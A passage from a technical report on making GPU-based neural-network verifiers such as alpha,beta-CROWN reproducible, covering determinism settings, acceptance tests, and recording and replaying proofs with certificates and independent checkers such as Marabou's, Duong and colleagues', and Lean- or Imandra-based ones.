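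If a program uses PyTorch's compiler, the main switch also stops the compiler from using timings to choose between kernels when the choice would affect the numerical results.

Reduced precision threatens accuracy more than repeatability. NVIDIA GPUs since the Ampere generation can round the inputs of a matrix multiplication to the TF32 format. MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for medical-imaging software, lists a 10-bit fraction for TF32, compared with 23 bits for single precision. In TF32, 0.3 becomes about 0.30005. PyTorch leaves TF32 off by default for matrix multiplications but on for cuDNN convolutions. One GPU will repeat the rounded result exactly, but a V100 has no TF32 and computes the same convolution in full single precision. A verifier should turn TF32 off everywhere, because the rounding error can exceed a proof's margin when that margin is small. The SOL compiler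 has separate switches for half-precision sums, which matter only if the verifier computes in half precision.

Seeds fix the starting points of the attack. Python, NumPy and PyTorch keep separate random number generators, and each needs its own seed. The same seed may still give different numbers on another GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five GPU models produced identical random integers in lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 the older T40 deviated. A verification run can exceed that size. The competition settings for ACAS Xu that MathWorks reproduces use 10,000 random starts with five input values each, so the attack needs at least 50,000 numbers. A team could avoid the problem by drawing the starting points once on a CPU and storing them in a file.

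### Batches, clocks and CPU solvers

Even with these settings, the batch size can change the last digits of a subproblem's results, and PyTorch's *numerical accuracy* contains a general warning about this effect. The team should therefore turn off automatic batch enlargement and choose a fixed size that fits the smallest GPU it plans to use. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's test, a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights needed 212 MB of GPU memory with batches of 512 and 1,537 MB with batches of 4,096, nearly all of it for the slopes α.

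A batch still shrinks when few subproblems are left, but it shrinks the same way on every run if the bounds repeat. Early stopping and pruning also depend only on computed bounds, so a team that needs repeatable runs on only one machine can leave them on. On a second GPU model, a difference in the last digit of a bound can change the workload through either of them too. The power-grid configuration file, GenBaB's *ml4acopf/config.yaml*, largely removes both by turning off pruning and allowing an early stop only after 200 steps without improvement, in optimisations of at most 200 steps.

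To repeat exactly, a run cannot depend on any setting measured in seconds. For ACAS Xu, both delays could return to their very long defaults, or be made so short that they have always expired by the end of the first round. Either choice changes the search, so the team would need to check how many properties the verifier can still prove. The overall time limit could be replaced with a set number of rounds, as in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's runs, which needs no new accounting.

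Some problems also involve solvers on the CPU. The developers' guide lists four competition benchmarks that need Gurobi and one that needs IBM's CPLEX. CTRAIN sets the number of parallel solvers from the number of processor cores, with 28 as the default. Each solver may be deterministic by itself (parallel search in a rival product is by default, according to FICO's *DETERMINISTIC*), but 28 solvers will tighten the bounds on more neurons in ten minutes than 8 will. So the number of solvers must be fixed, and each call needs a work limit.

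### Freezing the software

The environment in the developers' guide fixes the versions of PyTorch and most other dependencies. But users install CPLEX separately, and the guide allows any version from 22.1.0 upwards, so two teams could follow the instructions and run different versions of the solver.

A container, a single file that holds a program with all its libraries, gives tighter control. Its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents, lets an assessor confirm that two machines have the same software. But a container normally uses the host machine's GPU driver, so the team has to record the driver version and GPU model separately. Gurobi also needs a licence key, so an archived container may be useless if the key has expired.

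The table lists the settings with what each one removes and what it leaves open.

| Setting | Source of variation it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's deterministic option on | depends on the version's source code | batch sizes, clocks, other GPU models |
| use_deterministic_algorithms on, warn_only off | known operations whose results vary between runs | overlapping memory writes, errors in PyTorch's list |
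| CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG set | changes of method caused by scratch memory | different methods for different matrix shapes |
| cuDNN "benchmark" off | choice of convolution method by timing | methods that vary by themselves |
| cuDNN "deterministic" on | methods that vary by themselves | different methods on other GPU models |
| TF32 off | large rounding gap between GPUs with and without it | ordinary single-precision rounding |
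| Seeds for Python, NumPy and PyTorch | different starting points for the attack | different random numbers on some GPU models |
| Fixed batch size, no automatic enlargement | dependence on free memory | running out of memory on a smaller GPU |
| Limit on rounds, no delays in seconds | dependence on speed | unpredictable running time |
| Fixed number of CPU solvers, each with a work limit | dependence on core count and processor load | solver version and processor model |
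| Container, with the driver version recorded | software updates | retired hardware, expired licences |

### What it costs

No one has published a measurement of how much deterministic operations slow down α,β-CROWN. PyTorch's developers say only that these operations are often slower, and NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, written for a toolkit that trains vision models, adds that they use more memory. A verifier might therefore have to use smaller batches.

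The nearest overall figure for the slowdown comes from a different task, training language models by reinforcement learning. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* reports a typical throughput loss of 10% to 30%, or considerably more when the training also uses a deterministic reward model. If a verifier lost 10% to 30%, a question that now takes 80 seconds would take between 89 and 114. With a 100-second limit, turning on determinism could therefore change a "holds" into an "unknown". The loss could also be much larger or close to zero, depending on which operations the network uses, so a team should measure it on its own networks before setting any limits.

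### An acceptance test

A reasonable test would use about 20 questions, including quick proofs, long searches, counterexamples, at least one that uses Gurobi, and several proofs whose lower bounds are close to zero. Every run would start in a new process and stop after the same number of rounds. After each round, the program would save the number of subproblems and a hash of all their bounds, which is a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, changes if any bit changes. Comparing printed decimals isn't enough, because rounding can hide small differences.

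The rarer the difference the team wants to catch, the more runs the test needs. If one run in 20 differs, the chance that 20 runs all match is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, which is too high. With 60 runs, the chance falls to 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the first machine should run each question 60 times, with some runs after a reboot and others while another program is using the GPU.

The team then repeats the test on a second GPU model, where exact agreement is unlikely. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for checking language-model outputs, reports that two H100 machines with identical containers produced matching hashes in all 10,000 runs, while the outputs of an A100 and an H100 differed by about 10⁻⁷. The test on the second GPU model therefore needs different pass criteria.

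| Quantity | Same machine | Second GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | identical | never "holds" on one and "violated" on the other; investigate any "unknown" |
| Bounds before any tuning or splitting | identical bits | equal within the estimated rounding error |
| Bounds during the search | identical bits | every proved limit exceeds the rounding error |
| Number of subproblems | identical after every round | recorded, with no pass mark |

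Comparing the smallest lower bounds directly across GPU models would be a mistake, because they can differ even when both runs are correct. In the worked example, where the property is f(x) ≥ 0, one valid search tree proved f(x) ≥ 0.3 and another proved only f(x) ≥ 0.05. Only the first bounds, computed before the optimiser tunes the slopes, should agree closely on both machines.

The team should also check that the test can fail. Running it once with a batch size of 32 instead of 64 should change at least some hashes. If none change, the program is probably not recording what the team thinks it is. The position of a real mismatch helps to find its cause. A difference in the first bounds suggests that the kernels are responsible. If the first bounds match but the subproblem counts start to differ several rounds later, the cause is more likely to be changing batch sizes or a leftover time setting.

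### Whether an exact repeat is worth having

A deterministic mode is most useful during development. If a false "holds" verdict appears once in 50 runs, an engineer may spend days trying to reproduce it, whereas a deterministic program produces it every time. Regression tests also become easier to interpret, because any difference after an update must come from the update.

AliceO2, the software for the ALICE particle detector at CERN, has a deterministic mode for debugging, testing and validation. Small rounding differences occasionally change whether the software accepts a particle track it has reconstructed. The deterministic mode turns off compiler optimisations that affect rounding and adds sorting steps after GPU kernels, which should make results identical on CPUs and GPUs. A verifier could similarly sort its subproblems before it chooses the next batch.

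A deterministic mode would also satisfy an assessor who takes the strict reading.

A run that repeats exactly can still give a wrong answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, describes running α,β-CROWN with several seeds on two small networks. On one network, the version tested had a soundness bug that appeared with every seed. On the other, it found counterexamples for between 55.6% and 66.7% of the questions across five seeds. A team that fixed an unlucky seed would miss some of those counterexamples on every run and might be reassured by the consistent results. It makes more sense to search for counterexamples with many seeds and keep one fixed seed for tests that compare results bit for bit.

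*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) calls non-determinism "a major unsolved challenge" for dependable neural network verification. However, its experiments concern networks trained from different seeds. Proofs for different networks can legitimately differ, so a deterministic verifier would not change that variation.

The other weakness is that, according to PyTorch's developers, completely reproducible results are "not guaranteed across PyTorch releases, individual commits, or different platforms". *RepDL* (2025) describes a library that, like the one Donaghy and colleagues wrote, aims to produce identical bits on every system. Such a library also has to use one fixed method to compute functions like the exponential, which different systems compute in different ways. Moving α,β-CROWN to such a library would mean replacing most of the fast kernels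 it relies on.

An airliner can stay in service for thirty years, and cars often last fifteen or more, far longer than any GPU model stays on sale. A developer could store spare GPUs with the container, a licence key and a computer that accepts the old driver. If all of it still worked decades later, a matching rerun would show that the old machine still produces the same result, but it would give the assessor no further reason to believe that result is correct.

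## Recording a proof and replaying it

Once a developer has saved a proof, anyone can check it on an ordinary CPU. They do not need the machine that found it, even though the search may have depended on thread timing, batch sizes and wall-clock time.

For a "violated" verdict, the log is the counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. The log should hold the exact bits of every input value, because rounding to six digits may change the input slightly, which can change the result of the check close to the boundary. It should also name the program that computed the output. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some tools had recorded no output, or one that didn't match the output from ONNX Runtime.

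The log for a "holds" verdict contains the tree of splits and, for each leaf, the numbers that prove its bound. A leaf is a subproblem that the verifier proved without splitting it again.

### Checking the two-leaf proof

In the worked example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.3 for x between −1 and 1, and the property is f(x) ≥ 0. The verifier splits on the ReLU and proves both halves. A log in the style of α,β-CROWN would look like this:

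| Leaf | ReLU | β | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | off (x ≤ 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| right | on (x ≥ 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The log has no α, because neither leaf contains an undecided ReLU. The checker reads the network, the region and the property from the original files and then works through the log:

1. It confirms that the leaves cover the region. Every split must have an "on" branch and an "off" branch for the same neuron, and every branch must end in a leaf. If the right leaf is missing, the checker rejects the log, even though the left leaf is valid.
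2. It confirms that every β is at least zero and every α lies between 0 and 1, since other values can give false bounds.
3. It recomputes each bound from the network's weights. On the right, f(x) ≥ (0.5 − β)x + 0.3, which is 0.3 when β = 0.5. On the left, x is never positive, so adding βx can only lower the function, and f(x) ≥ (β − 0.5)x + 0.3, which is also 0.3.
4. It compares each bound with the threshold. Both are above zero, so the proof is valid.

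The checker doesn't use the limits in the last column. It doesn't need the best β either, since β = 0.49 would still give a bound of 0.29. Two GPUs that tune β to slightly different values therefore both produce valid logs, and replay works without any of the deterministic settings.

The checker's own arithmetic must be correct. A checker that calculates with fractions makes no rounding errors. The single-precision constant 0.3, for example, is exactly the fraction 5,033,165/16,777,216. Fractions are slow for deep networks, but floating-point arithmetic with outward rounding is faster.

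For a deeper network, the limits on each ReLU's input also need proof, because the two lines that enclose an undecided ReLU are valid only between those limits. If the checker accepted them without proof, one wrong limit in an early layer could invalidate every leaf. The log can also include the slopes α used to compute these limits, or the checker can compute simpler, wider limits itself.

Such a log would be small enough to store. With 1,000 undecided ReLUs and 10,000 leaves, one single-precision slope α per ReLU and leaf takes 40 MB. The 2,000 bounds on the ReLU inputs need at most 1,000 slopes each, which adds at most 8 MB if the verifier computes these bounds only once, before the first split.

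### Marabou's certificates

The most thoroughly tested proof logs for neural networks come from Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs. Marabou describes each leaf as a set of linear equations with a permitted range for every variable. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended it to record a Farkas vector for each leaf. This vector is a list of multipliers, one per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that no values in the permitted ranges can satisfy the sum.

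In the right leaf of the worked example, let r be the output of the ReLU and y the output of the network. The equations are

r − 0.5x + 0.3 − y = 0 and r − x = 0.

A counterexample would need a negative y, while x is at least zero. With the multipliers 1 and −1, the equations add up to

0.5x + 0.3 − y = 0.

The left side is at least 0.3 for every permitted x and y, so it can't equal zero, and the leaf contains no counterexample. The certificate for this leaf consists of the numbers 1 and −1.

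Some deductions about ReLUs don't follow from linear equations. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Marabou records each such deduction as a lemma, with its own proof vector and the name of the rule used, and the checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 questions about ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark. Marabou returned "holds" for 113 of them. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, but the team had to turn off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods because they couldn't yet produce proofs.

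The checker rejected 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves, or about one in 19,000. Because a proof needs every leaf to pass, these failures affected 16 of the 113 questions (14%). The researchers gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, a solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it proved each of them in under 20 seconds. All the verdicts were therefore correct, and only the recorded numbers were faulty, probably because of rounding. A developer could routinely use the same combination, with a fast verifier for the search and a slow, precise solver for the few leaves that fail.

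### How large the logs get

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average ACAS Xu proof from Marabou contains about 302,000 proof vectors. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs and five outputs, which Marabou encodes as 605 equations. Storing every vector in full, with one double-precision number per equation, would take about 1.5 GB. Marabou had 16 GB of memory and ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 questions.

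Most of the vectors belong to lemmas that the final proof doesn't need. Marabou records each lemma when it finds it, before it is clear whether the lemma will be useful. The new method starts from a finished leaf, looks up which limits its certificate uses, and keeps only the lemmas that those limits depend on, directly or through other lemmas. A second step uses the slack in each certificate to drop more lemmas. In the worked example, the sum is at least 0.3 but only needs to be above zero, so the program could drop lemmas that contribute less than 0.3 in total.

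The table shows averages with both steps, on a single CPU core. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Proof vectors | Checking time | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 | +10.7% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 | +6.9% |
| CORA (digit classifier) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −1.9% |
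| Robotics (navigation) | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | +5.4% |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | +1.7% |

Checking a proof is usually much faster than searching for one, but on the CORA benchmark the original proofs took longer to check (1,633 seconds) than to find (1,278 seconds). The number of vectors is a poor guide to checking time, since CORA's proofs had fewer vectors than ACAS Xu's but took 25 times as long to check.

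With the first step alone, no ACAS Xu question ran out of memory, and Marabou proved 107 properties instead of 82. Another 29 questions reached the five-hour time limit.

The second step may use up nearly all the slack in a certificate. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to check the proof with stricter rounding, because the slack protects the certificate from rounding errors. A developer could avoid this by having the program leave a fixed part of the slack untouched.

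Shrinking the network also shortens the proof. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part proof. One part proves the property for a smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's range of outputs always includes the original's output.

The simplification replaces neurons that have similar ranges with an interval covering their possible contribution to the next layer. In one example, three neurons have outputs in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and feed a neuron in the next layer with weights 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution lies in [−0.55, −0.45], so the program deletes them and adds that interval to the next neuron's constant term. A checker can repeat this calculation exactly without knowing why the program chose those three neurons.

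Under this scheme, any fast verifier can first test the simplified network without recording anything. The slower, proof-producing verifier runs only if the fast one returns "holds". If the simplified network is too coarse, the program restores some detail and tries again. α,β-CROWN could run the fast test on a GPU, and its run-to-run variation would not reach the log. Elboher and colleagues describe the design as work in progress that they have yet to implement and measure, so the expected savings are unproven.

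### Proofs from α,β-CROWN

A log can also leave out the multipliers and keep only the tree. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) chose this design in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* so that different verifiers could share one format, and they adapted α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou to write it. Each leaf is one entry that lists the neurons the verifier fixed as on or off, while the weights stay in the ONNX file. The worked example needs two entries, one with the ReLU's input below zero and one with it at or above zero.

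The checker first confirms that the tree is complete. For each leaf, it then encodes the network, the region, the negation of the property and the leaf's on-off choices as a mixed-integer program, and runs Gurobi to show that it has no solution. Most leaves have many undecided neurons, so Gurobi may have to search through their on-off patterns. The check is therefore partly a new search by a different solver, which makes it good independent evidence, but its result can again depend on the time limit.

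Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 400 true robustness properties of 16 image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. NeuralSAT and the new checker together completed 363 of them, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. Much of that gap comes from the verifiers, so a separate test on 54 problems that Marabou had solved compares the checkers more fairly. The slowest check took 38 seconds with the new checker and 785 with Marabou's. The labels for mean and median seem to be swapped in the conference slides. If so, the median times were 3 and 4 seconds, and the means were 9 and 204.

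The checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs, depending on the verifier and its settings, so up to about one "holds" verdict in 16 remained unconfirmed. Some of the unconfirmed proofs had small trees, and Duong and colleagues attribute the failures to leaves that were too hard for Gurobi.

The two GPU verifiers produced quite different proofs. α,β-CROWN's had an average of 230 sub-proofs and NeuralSAT's had 95, but α,β-CROWN's were easier, with an average of 414 undecided neurons compared with 601. The checker could handle both, so it should also handle proofs from two α,β-CROWN runs that split different neurons. After the checker proves a leaf, it tries to prove the parent, and if that succeeds it skips the other branch, so it doesn't follow the recorded tree exactly.

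The tests left out ACAS Xu because verifiers can solve it without splitting any neurons, and α,β-CROWN's competition settings for that benchmark split the input region instead. This kind of proof is the most important case to add for aviation. Its log would list the boxes the region was split into, and the checker would have to confirm that they cover the whole region, which is no harder than checking on-off patterns.

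The choice of log determines how much work the checker has to do.

| Log | Work at each leaf | Can the check run out of time? |
|---|---|---|
| tree only | solve a mixed-integer program | yes, if a leaf is hard |
| tree and Farkas vectors | add up equations | only if the log is very large |
| tree, α and β | one pass of bound propagation | only if the log is very large |

For evidence that has to last thirty years, a log with multipliers is the safer choice, because the amount of work needed to replay it is known in advance and a future assessor won't need a powerful commercial solver. A tree-only log is far smaller and easier to add to an existing verifier, and a developer can use it to generate the multipliers later.

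### Trust in the checker

A bug in the checker can let a false proof through, so the checker should be short and simple. Duong and colleagues' checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with roughly 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. They also tested its core with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths. For this test they removed the optimisations and assumed that Gurobi was correct, and the exploration stopped at a time limit. Gurobi is much larger than the checker and calculates in floating point, so a cautious assessor would want a second solver to recheck the leaves with thin margins.

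Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. It is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so it could share some of the weaknesses it is supposed to catch. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that it accepts only valid certificates. This includes a proof of the Farkas lemma on which those certificates depend.

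The Imandra checker calculates with numbers of unlimited precision, which makes it slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users trade some reliability for speed by choosing faster, unverified data structures or by accepting parts of a proof unchecked. A certification file should therefore state which mode the developer used.

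Two gaps remain between Marabou and a verified result. In 2025, Isac and colleagues still listed proofs of bound-tightening lemmas as a planned extension of the verified checker. The 2022 version of Marabou also simplified each question in a preprocessing step before it began recording the proof. If that step contained a bug, the proof could be correct but apply to the wrong question. A checker closes this gap only if it starts from the original network and property files.

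The closest work for the kind of bounds that α,β-CROWN computes is *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. It defines precisely what each operation in a network computes and uses that same definition in every proof about the network. Its own bounding methods include interval bounds with a machine-checked soundness proof and a version of CROWN's backward pass. When these methods give bounds that are too loose, it takes bounds and certificates from an untrusted outside solver and checks them with a small program.

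A GPU verifier needs this arrangement. α,β-CROWN could search with any kernels and batch sizes, and Lean would accept only the results it could confirm. A shared definition also helps with ONNX, whose files leave some details of the computation unspecified. *TorchLean* describes verifying the full pipeline as still hard.

Elboher and colleagues point to another approach, in which developers write a verifier's bounding rules in a special-purpose language and a program proves them sound. Each rule has to be proved only once, and the proof doesn't require a log of any run. But it doesn't cover rounding errors or a corrupted file in a particular run, so it complements a log and can't replace it.

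### Replaying a computation instead of a proof

In two other systems, "verify" means to confirm that somebody performed a computation as promised. These systems do not prove any property of the network.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) concerns a client who pays a company to train a model and wants an auditor to repeat the training on another type of GPU. The company calculates in higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each step. This removes most differences between GPUs, but two nearly equal values can still round differently. For example, if one GPU computes 0.1234999 and another computes 0.1235001, rounding to three decimal places gives 0.123 and 0.124. The company therefore logs the direction of rounding whenever a value is close to a halfway point, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA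 GPU produced identical models for an image classifier and the language model GPT-2.

TAO, the 2025 protocol that sets an acceptable range for each type of operation, allows results to differ in their exact bits. If two parties disagree about an output, they compare intermediate results to narrow the dispute down to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. A referee then checks whether that operation's result is within the permitted rounding error. Checking one operation at a time keeps the tolerances small, because differences from earlier layers don't accumulate.

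A developer could apply either method to a run of α,β-CROWN. A rounding log would let an assessor repeat the run on a newer GPU and get the same search tree, but the repeated run would also reproduce any bug in the verifier. Tolerances add the risk of missing a rounding error that pushes a slightly negative lower bound above zero. Such an error is well within any reasonable tolerance, so the run would pass even though the verifier had dropped a subproblem it hadn't proved.

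Replaying the computation is still useful where no proof exists. An "unknown" verdict has no certificate, and neither does a claim that an attack with 10,000 starting points found nothing. An assessor who needs to confirm that a developer ran such a test can only repeat the computation or spot-check it.

### Leaves that fail a stricter check

α,β-CROWN drops a subproblem as soon as its lower bound passes zero, so thin margins will be common in its logs. Even when a property holds comfortably, many leaves can have lower bounds barely above zero, and a checker that rounds every lower bound down may reject some of them.

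This can happen in the worked example if the property is f(x) ≥ 0.3 instead of f(x) ≥ 0. The constant stored in single precision is slightly above 0.3, so the property only just holds in exact arithmetic. If the GPU recorded β as 0.4999999 instead of 0.5, the checker gets a bound of about 0.29999991 and rejects the leaf. With the original threshold of zero, the checker would accept the leaf despite the same error in β.

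The developer can deal with a rejected leaf without starting a new search. The checker can first repeat the calculation in double precision or with fractions, using the same α and β. If the bound is still too low, the developer can tune the multipliers for that leaf, split it again and add the new leaves to the log, or use a precise solver, as Isac and colleagues did with cvc5. If none of this works, the leaf may contain a real counterexample that the GPU's rounding had hidden.

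Avoiding the problem during the search takes less work. A developer who needs f(x) ≥ 0 can have the verifier prove f(x) ≥ 0.001 instead, which gives every leaf some slack but requires a few more splits.

### Runs that stop too early

A run that reaches its time limit leaves no complete proof. In the procedure that Duong and colleagues describe, the verifier returns the tree only after closing the last open subproblem, so even a run that was 99% finished leaves nothing to check.

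This is a software design choice that a developer could change. Each leaf the verifier has proved stays proved regardless of what happens to the others. If the program saved its tree at regular intervals, another machine could load the open subproblems and continue, and the final log would be as good as one from a single run. Where the verifier splits the input region, a partial log is also useful by itself, because it shows which boxes are safe and which still need testing.

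Recording takes time and memory, so it can cause a timeout. In the MaxLeaky tests by Isac and colleagues, every version with the extra bookkeeping proved slightly fewer properties than the original. A developer should therefore set time limits with recording turned on.

### Proofs about the exact network

A replayed proof usually concerns the network in exact arithmetic, however careful the checker is. Murray built altered networks that got false certificates even from a certifier with a machine-checked correctness proof. In the digit classifier, Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and had the output layer subtract the resulting amount. The addition causes rounding errors that the subtraction can't remove.

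A log makes this gap easier to close, because the checker can replace the threshold of zero with δ, the bound on the deployed network's rounding error. In the worked example both limits are 0.3, so the proof covers any machine with a δ of up to 0.3. When the manufacturer replaces the aircraft's processor, an engineer calculates the new δ and rechecks the old log without running another search.

The simplified networks that Elboher and colleagues use could also account for rounding error. Their neurons already have intervals in place of constant terms, and an engineer could widen each interval by the largest possible rounding error in the neuron's sum under any order of addition. A proof for the widened network would then apply directly to the deployed one. Elboher and colleagues don't propose this use, and the wider intervals would make some properties impossible to prove, but the approach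 needs no new kind of checker.
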